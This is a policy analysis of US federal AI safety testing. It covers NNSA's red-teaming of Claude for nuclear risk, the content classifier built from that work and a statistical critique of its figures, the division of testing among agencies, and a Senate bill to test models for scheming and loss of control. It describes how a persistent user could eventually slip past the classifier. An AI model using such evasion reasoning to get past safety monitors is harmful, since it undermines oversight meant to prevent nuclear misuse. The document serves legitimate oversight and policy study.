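This is useful research, and the laboratories are a good place for it because they have real accelerators and control rooms for testing the results. It is also small in scale and at an early stage. Phase I awards, the smaller kind, pay $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months. Nine awards at the top of that range would total $6.75 million, about a ninth of the largest single award in July, which went to nuclear energy. A nine-month project selected in July 2026 cannot finish before April 2027, so it is too soon to expect results.

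The test for advancing to Phase II may not suit safety work. Each Phase I team has to show with numbers whether its use of AI is on course for a "transformative" scientific or energy capability. After six months, or nine with an extension, the department decides whether the team may go on to the larger Phase II. This is a reasonable way to judge a method for finding new alloys, but a guardrail's purpose is to prevent harm, so a team that builds a good one may find it hard to express the benefit as faster discovery. Security teams could instead measure how many simulated attacks they stop, but reviewers would have to accept that as an advantage.

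None of the nine titles concerns testing models for dangerous knowledge. The July list includes a Yale project on generative AI for designing genomes, along with several on proteins and microbes. These projects may be harmless, but Hanke and colleagues had urged the department during the FASST consultation to set risk thresholds for biological design before testing any model. The public competition had no topic for such tests, though biology projects could run their own or NNSA could run them elsewhere.

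### Built in or thin?

On a favorable reading, the mission has few dedicated safety projects because it builds safety into every part. The models consortium has a safety team whose software others can reuse, the cloud controls access, and the teams attack their own demonstrations. Many projects also use physics-informed AI, which builds known scientific laws into a model so that its predictions stay physically consistent. Engineers generally prefer to build security in from the start, since adding it to a finished system tends to leave gaps. Counting projects with "safety" in the title would then understate the mission's safety work.

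The opposing view is that safety work goes undone when everyone shares responsibility for it. The order does not make any official responsible for how the models behave, and the yearly report need not cover the subject. The department's overview page describes the mission under three headings, the challenges, the platform and collaboration, but has none for safety. Other agencies do not obviously fill the gap. In the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), the director of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, described the agency's contribution as applying AI to manufacturing and cybersecurity.

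The favorable reading is fairly convincing for cybersecurity, because someone is responsible for that work. The order sets cybersecurity duties, an expert group was writing a plan, the cloud has specific controls, and the grant competition had a separate cybersecurity topic that plausibly accounts for most of the nine projects. Gil's account of the red teams is consistent with this, although it gives no figures.

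The case is much weaker for assurance and for testing whether models could help people do dangerous things. Physics-informed methods make some errors less likely, but a prediction can obey conservation of energy and still be wrong. The only other public evidence for assurance is two team names, a working group on validation and one or two of the nine projects. There is even less evidence of testing for dangerous abilities, unless the consortium's safety team does it. The mission also has no counterpart to the risk program in the Senate's FASST bill.

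This gap will matter more as the platform grows. In August 2026 the department launched a Genesis Open Models Initiative. If it publishes model weights, somebody must first decide which models are too dangerous to release. Somebody must also decide which experiments an agent may start in the autonomous laboratories without asking a person. The cloud's "risk ownership" suggests that someone will be responsible for a break-in, but the order does not assign either of these decisions to anyone.

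## How classified nuclear tests of commercial AI models work

According to *AI*, a Department of Energy web page on the department's national security work, NNSA leads the government's safety tests of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk. The Genesis Mission's public grant competition left out this kind of testing. Only NNSA's work with Anthropic on the Claude models has a detailed public record. It started with red teaming and led to a content classifier, software that labels AI conversations as concerning or benign. Anthropic wrote most of that record and has a commercial interest in how the work looks.

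### Bringing Claude into a Top Secret environment

Tests that involve Restricted Data have to run in a classified environment, so the testers needed access to Claude inside one. Axios reported in November 2024 that Anthropic had used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, to prepare Claude for government use. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in a Top Secret environment before.

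Running the tests in a cloud has practical advantages. The cloud provider can supply the many specialized chips a large model needs, and the developer does not have to give a laboratory the model's weights, which are probably the developer's most valuable property.

Anthropic and Axios say the work began in April 2024, while others say February. The earlier date may refer to a first agreement and the later one to the first tests. NNSA began with Claude 3 Sonnet and moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot program that ran until February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been on sale since June 2024, so these tests could not have delayed its release, but they could still influence the safeguards on that model and later ones.

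In October 2024 President Biden issued a national security memorandum that called for AI safety tests in classified settings. It gave the department 120 days to seek a capability for rapid, systematic testing of AI models for nuclear risks. The capability was to include automated evaluations that staff would keep up to date, an interface for human red teamers, and technical and legal tools for moving models into classified settings quickly and securely. Speed matters because developers replace their models every few months, and if installation is slow, testers examine a model that most users have already stopped using.

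### What the red team did

NNSA staff red teamed Claude for about a year. Wendin Smith, then the NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios that national security required testing whether AI could produce outputs that posed nuclear or radiological risks.

Little else about the red teaming is public. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, citing the sensitivity of the work, but told Axios it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations so they could run their own tests. Its later account omits the number of testers and attempts, and any scale for grading the answers.

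It also leaves open whether NNSA received a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. When a model refuses a question, the tester learns that the safeguard worked but not whether the model knew the answer. Anthropic handles this problem in its chemical and biological tests by using "helpful-only" versions, which it has not trained to refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report published with the models in September, explains that refusals would otherwise have lowered the scores.

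The same card gives outsiders more detail about the biology and chemistry tests than they get about the nuclear ones. Experts in biology and chemistry developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Readers can see this disagreement and give the result less weight. NNSA's testers may have disagreed just as much about Claude's grasp of weapons physics, but only people with access to the results would know.

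### Turning secret findings into a content classifier

Anthropic had to build the safeguards, but the details of the problems NNSA had found through red teaming were likely to be classified, so NNSA could not simply pass them on. NNSA instead wrote a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a conversation about developing nuclear weapons from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list drew on the red teaming but stayed at a classification level that Anthropic's team was allowed to see.

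This is possible because recognizing a worrying question takes less secret knowledge than grading the answer. A pharmacist can notice a suspicious pattern of purchases without knowing how to make the drug. But a list of NNSA's concerns reveals something about which subjects matter, so the agency may have had to leave out the most revealing signs. If so, the content classifier would be weakest on the subjects NNSA guards most closely. Outsiders cannot check this because the list is not public.

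Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the indicators into a content classifier, software that examines conversations as they happen. The company compares it to an email spam filter. Like a spam filter, it sorts messages by type without having to verify their technical claims. It therefore cannot establish whether Claude gives correct weapons information, which was for the red team to assess.

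Anthropic and NNSA then tested the classifier on synthetic prompts rather than real conversations labeled by NNSA's experts, because Anthropic had to protect its users' data and NNSA could not share classified examples. NNSA supplied some examples, from which Anthropic generated hundreds of test cases, some concerning and some benign. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the labels it expected. Anthropic made corrections, and the two repeated the cycle. The final set had more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

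The method works around the secrecy on both sides, but it makes the test easier than real use. The indicators and the example prompts both came from NNSA, so a good score shows that the software can recognize what NNSA considers a concerning conversation. A real adversary might write differently. Repeated corrections can also inflate a score if developers use the same prompts to guide the corrections and to produce the final figures. Developers normally avoid this by setting some test cases aside. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported that Anthropic used the synthetic prompts for both training and testing, and Anthropic's account does not mention a separate set.

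### What the test figures imply

In this preliminary testing, the content classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right. Axios first reported the 5.2% of concerning prompts it missed as benign conversations labeled harmful, then corrected the story. The difference matters because a miss may let a dangerous conversation pass, while a false alarm casts suspicion on an innocent user.

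Anthropic did not give the number of prompts of each kind, but the proportions can be calculated from its percentages. If a share *p* of the prompts was concerning, the overall accuracy was 0.948*p* + (1 − *p*), because every benign label was right. Setting this equal to 0.962 gives *p* = 0.038 / 0.052, or about 73%. Because the published figures are rounded, the share could be anywhere from about 71% to 75%. At 73%, a set of 300 prompts would have had about 219 concerning prompts and 81 benign ones.

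The content classifier flagged none of the 81 benign conversations in the test, but that sample is too small to show that false alarms never happen. If the classifier wrongly flagged 3.7% of such conversations, the chance of it flagging none of 81 would be 0.963^81, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, the test is therefore compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 3.7%.

If concerning conversations are rare, a false-positive rate of 3.7% would make almost all of the content classifier's flags false. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is concerning and the classifier examines a million. It would catch about 95 of the 100 concerning conversations, but it would also flag about 37,000 of the 999,900 benign ones.

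| False alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 95 | about 37,000 | 0.26%, or 1 in 390 |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7%, or 1 in 12 |
| 0.0095% | 95 | 95 | 50% |

The table's last row gives the false-alarm rate at which half the flags would be right. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than this, testers would need to run about 32,000 benign prompts without a false alarm.

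The figure of one in 10,000 is an illustration. Anthropic has called nuclear conversations rare but has not published their share of traffic. Most people ask Claude about things like code or recipes, which a nuclear filter should almost never flag, so the false alarm rate over all traffic is probably well below the rate for benign nuclear questions. A larger share of flags would also be correct if the filter checked only nuclear conversations. If one in 100 of those were concerning, about 21% of flags would be correct at a false alarm rate of 3.7%, and about 91% at 0.1%.

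The test supports the claim that the content classifier distinguishes clear cases well. Anthropic took it to suggest that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, but the sample is too small to support that.

The detection rate is more reliable because it is based on a larger number of concerning prompts, about 219. Allowing only for chance, the true rate for similar prompts is somewhere between 91% and 97%. A persistent user would eventually get something past the content classifier. If each attempt had an independent 5.2% chance of escaping notice, the chance of at least one success would reach about 50% after 13 attempts. But the classifier would very probably have flagged most of the other attempts, so it is better at drawing attention to a suspicious account than at stopping any one exchange.

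### What happened in real traffic

By August 2025 Anthropic had deployed the content classifier on an unspecified percentage of Claude traffic, as an experimental part of its safeguards. The classifier could not detect anything in the remaining traffic, so its detection rate across all Claude conversations was lower than 94.8% by an unknown amount.

When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the content classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic used a second tool, called hierarchical summarization, to review many flagged conversations together. It identified these as harmless because, as a group, they were plainly discussions of the news.

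A second stage of review can make a poor first stage usable. At the table's false alarm rate of 0.1%, a review that removed nine out of ten false flags and kept every correct one would raise the share of flags that are correct from 8.7% to about 49%. Anthropic has not published how many false flags its own review removes. False flags caused by news events may be the easiest to remove because they come in groups with an obvious common cause, unlike a false flag on one engineering student's unusual question.

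The news episode also shows a limit of the synthetic prompts. They were clear examples of harmful and benign talk, while Anthropic found real conversations "more complex and surprising". The mix of benign conversations also changes over time. A war can suddenly fill the traffic with conversations that the software is more likely to flag by mistake, and a false alarm rate measured in a quiet month would then be too low.

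Anthropic's best evidence that the content classifier catches real attempts comes from its own red teamers. Some of them were running routine tests with deliberately concerning prompts, unaware that the classifier was active, and it flagged their prompts. This was a fairer trial than the synthetic test because the red teamers had not written their prompts to test the classifier. But they were trying to provoke the model, which may have made them easier to spot than somebody hiding a purpose, and Anthropic did not report how many of their prompts went unflagged. The number of misses in live traffic is also unknown, because nobody learns about a concerning conversation that the classifier and every other safeguard missed.

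The safeguard also depends on the developer running the model. Anyone who downloads an open model's weights can run it on their own computers without a content classifier. NNSA's red teaming could still show how dangerous such a model is, but the developer could not address the danger by monitoring use.

### Whether chatbots add to nuclear risk

Sceptics doubt that a chatbot makes much difference to who can get a nuclear weapon. The physics dates from the 1940s, and much of it has been in libraries for decades. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, accept that a non-state group might be able to build a crude device from public information, though they think a modern weapon is probably beyond it. The main obstacle for such a group is getting the nuclear material, which a language model cannot produce. States keep most of it in heavily secured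 facilities.

A government can make the material, but one with reactors or enrichment plants also has physicists and engineers, so it has less need of a chatbot's advice. On this view, the people who would gain most from the information cannot use it because they cannot make the material.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, comes close to the same conclusion in its *Research Update* (2026). It suggests that because material is a bigger obstacle than knowledge, the best course may be to focus on testing and strengthening the security of nuclear sites instead of on the abilities of AI models. This would also move much of the work from the Forum's members to the operators of those sites. The Forum funded the workshops behind Lackner and Kara's paper as well, although they describe their research as independent.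 They support their point about material with a 2006 study of terrorist bomb-making, which predates modern chatbots, so the point doesn't rest on the industry's word.

One reply is that the sceptics overlook intermediate cases, such as a state starting a secret program with a reactor and very few specialists. Even if it knew the physics, it would still have many engineering problems to solve, and a model that helped with them could save time or let the state manage with fewer experts. The model would not need secret information, because it can combine public facts in ways that a small team would take months to work out. This is plausible, but nobody has published evidence that any model has given a weapons program such help, and the results that might settle the matter are classified.

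Participants in the workshops gave a different reply, that AI could make the material easier to obtain. The Forum and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, where Lackner works, brought together nuclear security experts and AI developers in 2025 to discuss theft of material that could be used in a weapon and sabotage that would release a lot of radiation. The experts expected AI to help mainly in choosing a target and planning an attack, since models can gather and combine large amounts of public information about a site. They thought AI would speed up existing threats more than create new ones. Some pointed out that older software can also sift large amounts of data, so it was unclear how much the newest models added.

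If that reply is right, it supports testing AI models, but not necessarily NNSA's tests of Claude. The workshops excluded weapon design because progress there requires classified information, but the indicators that NNSA gave Anthropic concern weapons development. A model could do well against a red team asking about weapons and still help somebody study a power plant's defenses. The Forum also warns that dangerous knowledge is hard to isolate in this area, because the threat is much like that to other infrastructure. A question about a site's layout can come from a contractor or a journalist, and a content classifier has less evidence to work with than when somebody asks how to design a weapon.

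The case for NNSA's tests depends more on prudence. A nuclear explosion would do enormous harm, a year of red teaming costs little by comparison, and companies cannot do this work alone. The Forum concedes that without detailed knowledge of the threats, developers struggle to work out how harm might occur, design good tests or decide what level of risk is too high. The sceptics' judgment also has to be revisited as models improve, because it may well have been right about Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 and still be wrong about a model that can plan experiments and write simulation code. Repeated tests by people who know the answers are a reasonable way to check whether that judgment still holds.

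Sceptics also complain that nobody outside can check the findings. Both parties benefit from a favourable account of the tests. Anthropic was competing for government customers, and Axios noted that it had announced a deal to offer Claude to US intelligence agencies only the week before it revealed the NNSA tests. The work gives NNSA a leading part in a new field. Anthropic can say that government experts examined its model, but the public cannot learn whether the examination went well.

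Secrecy justifies withholding some of this information, but not all of it. NNSA cannot publish graded answers without confirming parts of a weapon design. It might be able to publish a single overall rating, on a scale like the one Anthropic uses for biology, or say whether each new model was more helpful than the last. A derivative classifier (a trained official who decides what is classified) would first have to agree that this revealed nothing classified. Cleared auditors from outside NNSA could inspect the rest. The content classifier needs less secrecy, and Anthropic could publish the number of prompts of each kind and the share of live flags that proved correct. Until NNSA or Anthropic does something like this, the public evidence will not show whether Claude adds to nuclear risk.

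### Later models and other developers

Anthropic said in August 2025 that it was continuing its evaluations with NNSA, but its later reports contain little about nuclear risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, has less than a page on radiological and nuclear risks, compared with about 12 pages on biological risks. The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no nuclear section. The February card covers "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risks, whereas the September card has only "CB" evaluations and thresholds.

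NNSA may have continued testing despite the missing section, since Anthropic had never published NNSA's findings and could omit them from a card while the work went on. The work may also have ended or shrunk. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported that by March the department was reviewing all its uses of Anthropic's technology under a presidential order to stop using it. A reader of the September card cannot tell whether any cleared expert examined Anthropic's most capable models for nuclear knowledge before their release.

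Even less is public about tests of other companies' models. The Department of Energy's page refers to tests of "frontier AI models" without naming a developer. Anthropic has offered its approach to other AI companies through the Frontier Model Forum as a "blueprint" for work with NNSA, and a company spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily adopt the tool. Neither the offer nor the Forum's later update names a company that has done so.

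The Frontier Model Forum has since set up its own program, which aims to develop a shared understanding of the threats, ways to evaluate models, and safeguards, according to the Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*. One possible project is a set of nuclear security tests that use no sensitive or classified information. Any developer could run these before releasing a model, without waiting for space in a classified cloud. They would suit questions about the security of nuclear sites better than questions about weapon design, where a company would still need NNSA to judge the answers.

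## Which agency tests frontier models, and the laboratories' part in it

When NNSA was testing Claude for nuclear knowledge, two presidential documents directed the Energy Department to do such work. President Trump has since canceled both. His June 2026 directives give the main testing job to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's classified networks. They do not require the Energy Department to test commercial models for dangerous knowledge, but a Senate bill would make testing by the department compulsory for every very large model.

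| Document | What it asks of the Energy Department on testing | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Build tools and testbeds to evaluate models for nuclear, chemical, biological and infrastructure threats | Revoked January 2025 |
| National Security Memorandum 25, October 2024 | Lead nuclear and radiological tests of frontier models, through NNSA | Rescinded June 2026 |
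| TRAINS taskforce, November 2024 | Contribute experts from ten laboratories | Unclear; neither June 2026 directive mentions it |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Support evaluations that CAISI leads | Current policy, but only recommendations |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2, 2026 | Nothing by name | In force |
| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, June 5, 2026 | Help companies protect their models, possibly with joint red teaming | In force |

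### From one duty to a division of labor

President Biden's 2023 order gave the energy secretary 270 days to plan the department's AI evaluation tools and testbeds (controlled settings for trying out AI systems). It required developers of the largest models to report their red-team results to the Commerce Department, so the Energy Department had to build tests without any right to see the models. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

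The 2024 memorandum divided testing by subject. The AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, was to test models for help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, and for harmful autonomous behavior, according to Wccftech's *Biden Admin Releases Sweeping Set Of Actions To Protect AI Misuse*. NSA would run classified cyber tests, and NNSA received the nuclear and radiological work. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*, the department would also coordinate assessments of chemical, biological and other threats across the government, and lend expertise and facilities for testing in general. Its coordinating role overlapped with the institute's chemical and biological testing, which could easily have led to duplicated work.

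A month later the institute set up and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. Ten national laboratories joined, along with the defense and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health. The members were to develop test methods and run red-team exercises together. This was practical because it combined the institute's access to models with the laboratories' knowledge of weapons. The institute received major new models before and after release under its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas NNSA's only well-documented arrangement was with Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service notes that the institute's agreements left out other frontier developers and did not require anyone to publish the results.

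Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025. He asked it to lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, and his examples were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not nuclear weapons. He also listed Energy among the departments CAISI should work with on test methods. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 confirmed CAISI's lead role and recommended that it work with agencies with expertise in the various threats. In practice, CAISI would deal with the companies and do the unclassified work, and the laboratories would handle questions whose answers are classified. But the plan set no deadlines, and its recommendation does not bind the laboratories.

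### What the June 2026 memorandum leaves with the department

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance" in a single sentence. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), describes the 2024 memorandum as outdated and a burden on AI adoption. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption.

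Six clauses of the new memorandum assign tasks to the energy secretary, and two of those tasks are close to testing. One directs the secretary to work with the defense secretary and the heads of national intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with willing companies that protect advanced AI from theft. The threats include distillation attacks, in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. The partnerships "may" include joint red-team exercises and security research that companies cannot undertake alone. This security work would not show whether a model gives dangerous answers.

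The other clause concerns a plan for secure computing facilities, which should include an "AI test range" for national security uses. The White House science adviser and the budget office lead that plan, and Energy only coordinates with them. The remaining four clauses cover the use of the Genesis Mission for national security, exchanges of data and models, a reserve of outside experts, and a joint strategy on AI risk and security. The secretary has no role in the clause that matters most for testing, which requires NSA and the director of national intelligence to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. The methods were due on October 3, 2026.

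A more general clause directs all agencies to prioritize research on technologies that make AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable in their missions. A laboratory could cite this clause to support assurance research, although it sets no budget, target or deadline.

NNSA can still work against nuclear proliferation, and can examine a model if its developer agrees, because the new memorandum leaves agencies' statutory powers intact. The Energy Department's web page still describes NNSA as the government's lead on testing models for nuclear risks. But the 2024 memorandum had publicly required NNSA to do this testing, with a deadline and named partners. Without it, a future administrator could drop the work without violating any published directive. A classified annex, due by September 3, may have restored the requirement, but outsiders cannot check.

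### The voluntary review and its classified benchmark

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a process for assessing one danger, a model's skill at cyberattacks. Officials first build a classified benchmark, a standard set of scored tasks, and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can then ask whether a model it is still training qualifies. The NSA's director decides after consulting White House officials and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks.

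If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. In the order's text, the 30 days come before the first release to partners, which could be weeks or months before public release. Some press accounts, including Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*, instead describe the 30 days as the period before public release.

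An earlier draft had allowed 90 days for the review instead of 30. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes a post by David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, who called the reduction a "game changer" because developers could fit the review in with their other preparations and avoid delay. He also said the framework should apply only to models with a meaningful increase in cyber ability. The shorter period is less helpful to testers. NNSA's red team spent about a year on Claude, and even a fast nuclear test could be done within 30 days only if a classified environment were ready before the model arrived.

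Keeping a cyber benchmark secret stops developers from training a model on the tasks or holding its score just below the threshold, and stops hostile governments from learning which skills worry NSA. However, outsiders cannot judge whether the threshold is sensible. A benchmark limited to cyber skills could also miss a model that is poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens. This matters more for specialized scientific models, like those the Genesis Mission funds, than for general chatbots, because the most capable chatbots tend to be strong in many subjects.

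The order sets no consequence for a bad result and rules out mandatory licensing or approval of new models. According to the Congressional Research Service, the voluntary review could fail if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the time is too short to find the risks. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that the review could become something companies feel they must accept. That warning has some support, because the administration has separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. A company that remembers this may not feel free to refuse a review.

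### Whether the order or its framework includes the laboratories

Federal News Network reports that NSA, CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, are among the bodies that would design the framework. The order confirms this, but it also makes the Treasury a joint leader and gives NIST only a consulting role. It does not name the Energy Department, but the officials in charge may include the department because they must coordinate with "other agencies, as appropriate". Developers would grant access to "the Federal Government", not just to NSA, so NNSA could also examine a model during the same 30 days if the developer's conditions on use allowed it.

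The details depend on the administration's framework for testing AI models, which the White House had still not published on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was final but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. The framework may well give the laboratories a role, but officials have not disclosed which agencies take part, though they could do so without revealing any test questions.

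### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on AI, which he now calls super intelligence. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (CBS News) reports that the other three leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

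None of the force's members named in these reports comes from the Energy Department, and the reports don't mention any work for the laboratories. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the Pentagon, the justice and homeland security departments and the Federal Trade Commission among the agencies that the force will work with, though the list may be incomplete. The force will also study risks to energy infrastructure and biosecurity. The laboratories have a lot of experience in both subjects, so the force will probably consult them.

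The force must report within 120 days, by about the beginning of February 2027. Its report should cover standards for advanced models, and its charter reportedly proposes examining whether AI companies should have to tell the government about security breaches. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which relies on a Wall Street Journal account of the charter, says the recommendations will concern what agencies can do under existing authorities. That makes a new testing mandate for Energy less likely. So does the June memorandum, which already makes Clayton, in his other job, responsible with NSA for the government's standard test methods.

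### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced this bill on September 29, 2025. It would give the Energy Department the right to demand a model, which no directive has given it. The department would have 90 days after enactment to set up an evaluation program for "advanced" AI systems, which the bill defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

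Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over material such as code, training data and model weights. The department would offer classified tests, use red teams at least as skilled as real attackers, and give each developer a formal report. The tests would look for signs of loss of control, scheming by AI systems, and weaponization by hostile states or terrorists. The Senate's FASST bill included similar risks, deception and autonomy, but did not require companies to cooperate.

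A developer that released a system without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The penalty is for failing to take part, and the bill sets no passing score, so a developer that handed over everything could still release a model that did badly. Congress would then have to deal with the threat to public safety. The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days, and would also have to draw up options for managing superintelligence, including nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

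The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not become law. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described compulsory testing before release as an option for Congress. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, as the FASST bills did two years earlier, unless both chambers pass it first.

The argument for mandatory testing is that voluntary access may not last. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, expects voluntary information-sharing to be insufficient as transparency becomes more costly for companies. A developer with a dangerous model also has the most to lose from a test and can decline a voluntary one.

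The choice of the Energy Department is more debatable, because the bill would have it police an industry that it also promotes. The department is building its own AI models and recruiting AI companies as partners in the Genesis Mission. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict. It both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split it up because critics thought the promotion had weakened the regulation. The Energy Department inherited the promotional side. Congress could reduce the conflict by separating the examiners from the Genesis program, but the bill does not require this.

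### Comparing the three hosts

| | National laboratories | CAISI | NSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearances | Many staff with Q clearances, and sites approved for Restricted Data | Mainly unclassified evaluations | Highly cleared staff, but a Top Secret clearance is not a Q clearance |
| Computing | Some of the world's largest supercomputers, open and classified | No comparable machines of its own | Large, with few public details |
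| Subject knowledge | Nuclear weapons; also biology, chemistry and the power grid | Measurement and AI evaluation | Cyberattack and defense |
| Independence from developers | No rival commercial product, but partnerships with developers | Builds no frontier models, but needs developers' consent for access | Sets its own standard, and uses commercial models |
| Openness | Publishes much science, but not nuclear test results | Can publish most of its work | Classified benchmark and threshold |

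The laboratories have no real competitor in testing models on nuclear questions, because they employ the weapons designers who can grade the answers. Moving these designers to another agency would be slow and wasteful, since they keep their knowledge current by working on weapons. The laboratories' advantage is smaller on subjects outside Restricted Data, such as most pathogens, where university biologists can grade the answers.

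CAISI has the advantage that outsiders can check much of its work. Scale AI, for example, published results from DualChem, the chemistry benchmark it built with CAISI. When a method is published, critics can find mistakes in it and other institutes can repeat the test. CAISI is also the natural contact for a company that does not want to negotiate with five agencies. But its position is precarious, because the 2026 order reduced its parent agency to a consulting role and companies can stop cooperating at any time.

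The case for NSA rests on practical experience. To judge whether a model's attack is new or copies a known technique, a tester has to know what skilled attackers already do, including methods that have never become public. NSA studies foreign hackers and employs its own hackers. Its working relations with developers can also survive political trouble. Business Standard reports that NSA kept working with Anthropic while the defense secretary was trying to remove the company from military work, and at about that time the Energy Department was reviewing its own use of Anthropic's products.

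NSA's experience also gives it mixed motives. A model that finds unknown software flaws endangers American networks but is also useful for spying on foreign ones, and NSA would be judging it with both in mind. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers as independent assessors, while cleared officials keep the final decision.

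The four centers that the Federation of American Scientists suggests as assessors, including MITRE's and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, all work with the defense agencies. Sixteen of the Energy Department's laboratories have the same legal status and could meet most of the same conditions. They would be better assessors for nuclear and some biological questions, but a center that NSA already trusts could start sooner on cyber skills. The Federation assumes that such centers do not depend on developers' money, so a laboratory that did other paid AI work for a developer would have to keep its assessors well separated from that work.

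Dividing tests among agencies by subject, as in the 2024 memorandum, still seems the most sensible arrangement, because no single agency can grade every kind of answer. Its main drawback is that developers would face several reviews with different access rules. One agency could receive each model and pass it to the others, and the 2026 order comes close to setting this up. But the published text does not require NSA to include NNSA, and a model that scores below the cyber threshold need not go to either agency.

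## Assuring AI used in nuclear weapons work

The weapons laboratories have to decide for themselves how far to trust AI in their work, whichever agency tests commercial models for dangerous knowledge. Their plans for AI build on their existing method for judging computer simulations.

### Why the laboratories depend on simulation

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992. The directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia must still tell the energy secretary in writing every year whether the weapons are safe, reliable and effective, and whether the country needs to resume testing. According to the National Academies' *Overview*, the first chapter of a review that Congress requested in 2006, the laboratories base this judgment on simulations, records of past tests, experts' opinions and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

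Engineers establish trust in a simulation in three ways. Verification means checking that the code solves its equations correctly. Validation means comparing its predictions with experiments to see whether the equations describe reality well enough for the intended use. A code can pass verification but fail validation if it correctly solves the wrong equations. Uncertainty quantification means estimating how far the answer could be off, and why.

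Validation is the hard part of assessing nuclear weapons codes. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, a later chapter of the same review, explains that only experiments can show how far a code's equations depart from nature. A good match with old tests doesn't establish how accurate the code will be on a new problem, so experts have to judge how similar the new problem is to those tests. At the time of the review, the codes had four adjustable settings, or "knobs", which the laboratories tuned to match test data because they did not fully understand the underlying physics.

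### Comparing a margin with its uncertainty

In 2001 the laboratories began using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). NNSA endorsed it as its main way of assessing the stockpile, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons*. For each critical step in a weapon's operation, engineers estimate the margin M, which is the distance between the expected performance and the point of failure. They also estimate the uncertainty U, which is how far off the expected performance and the point of failure could be, and divide M by U.

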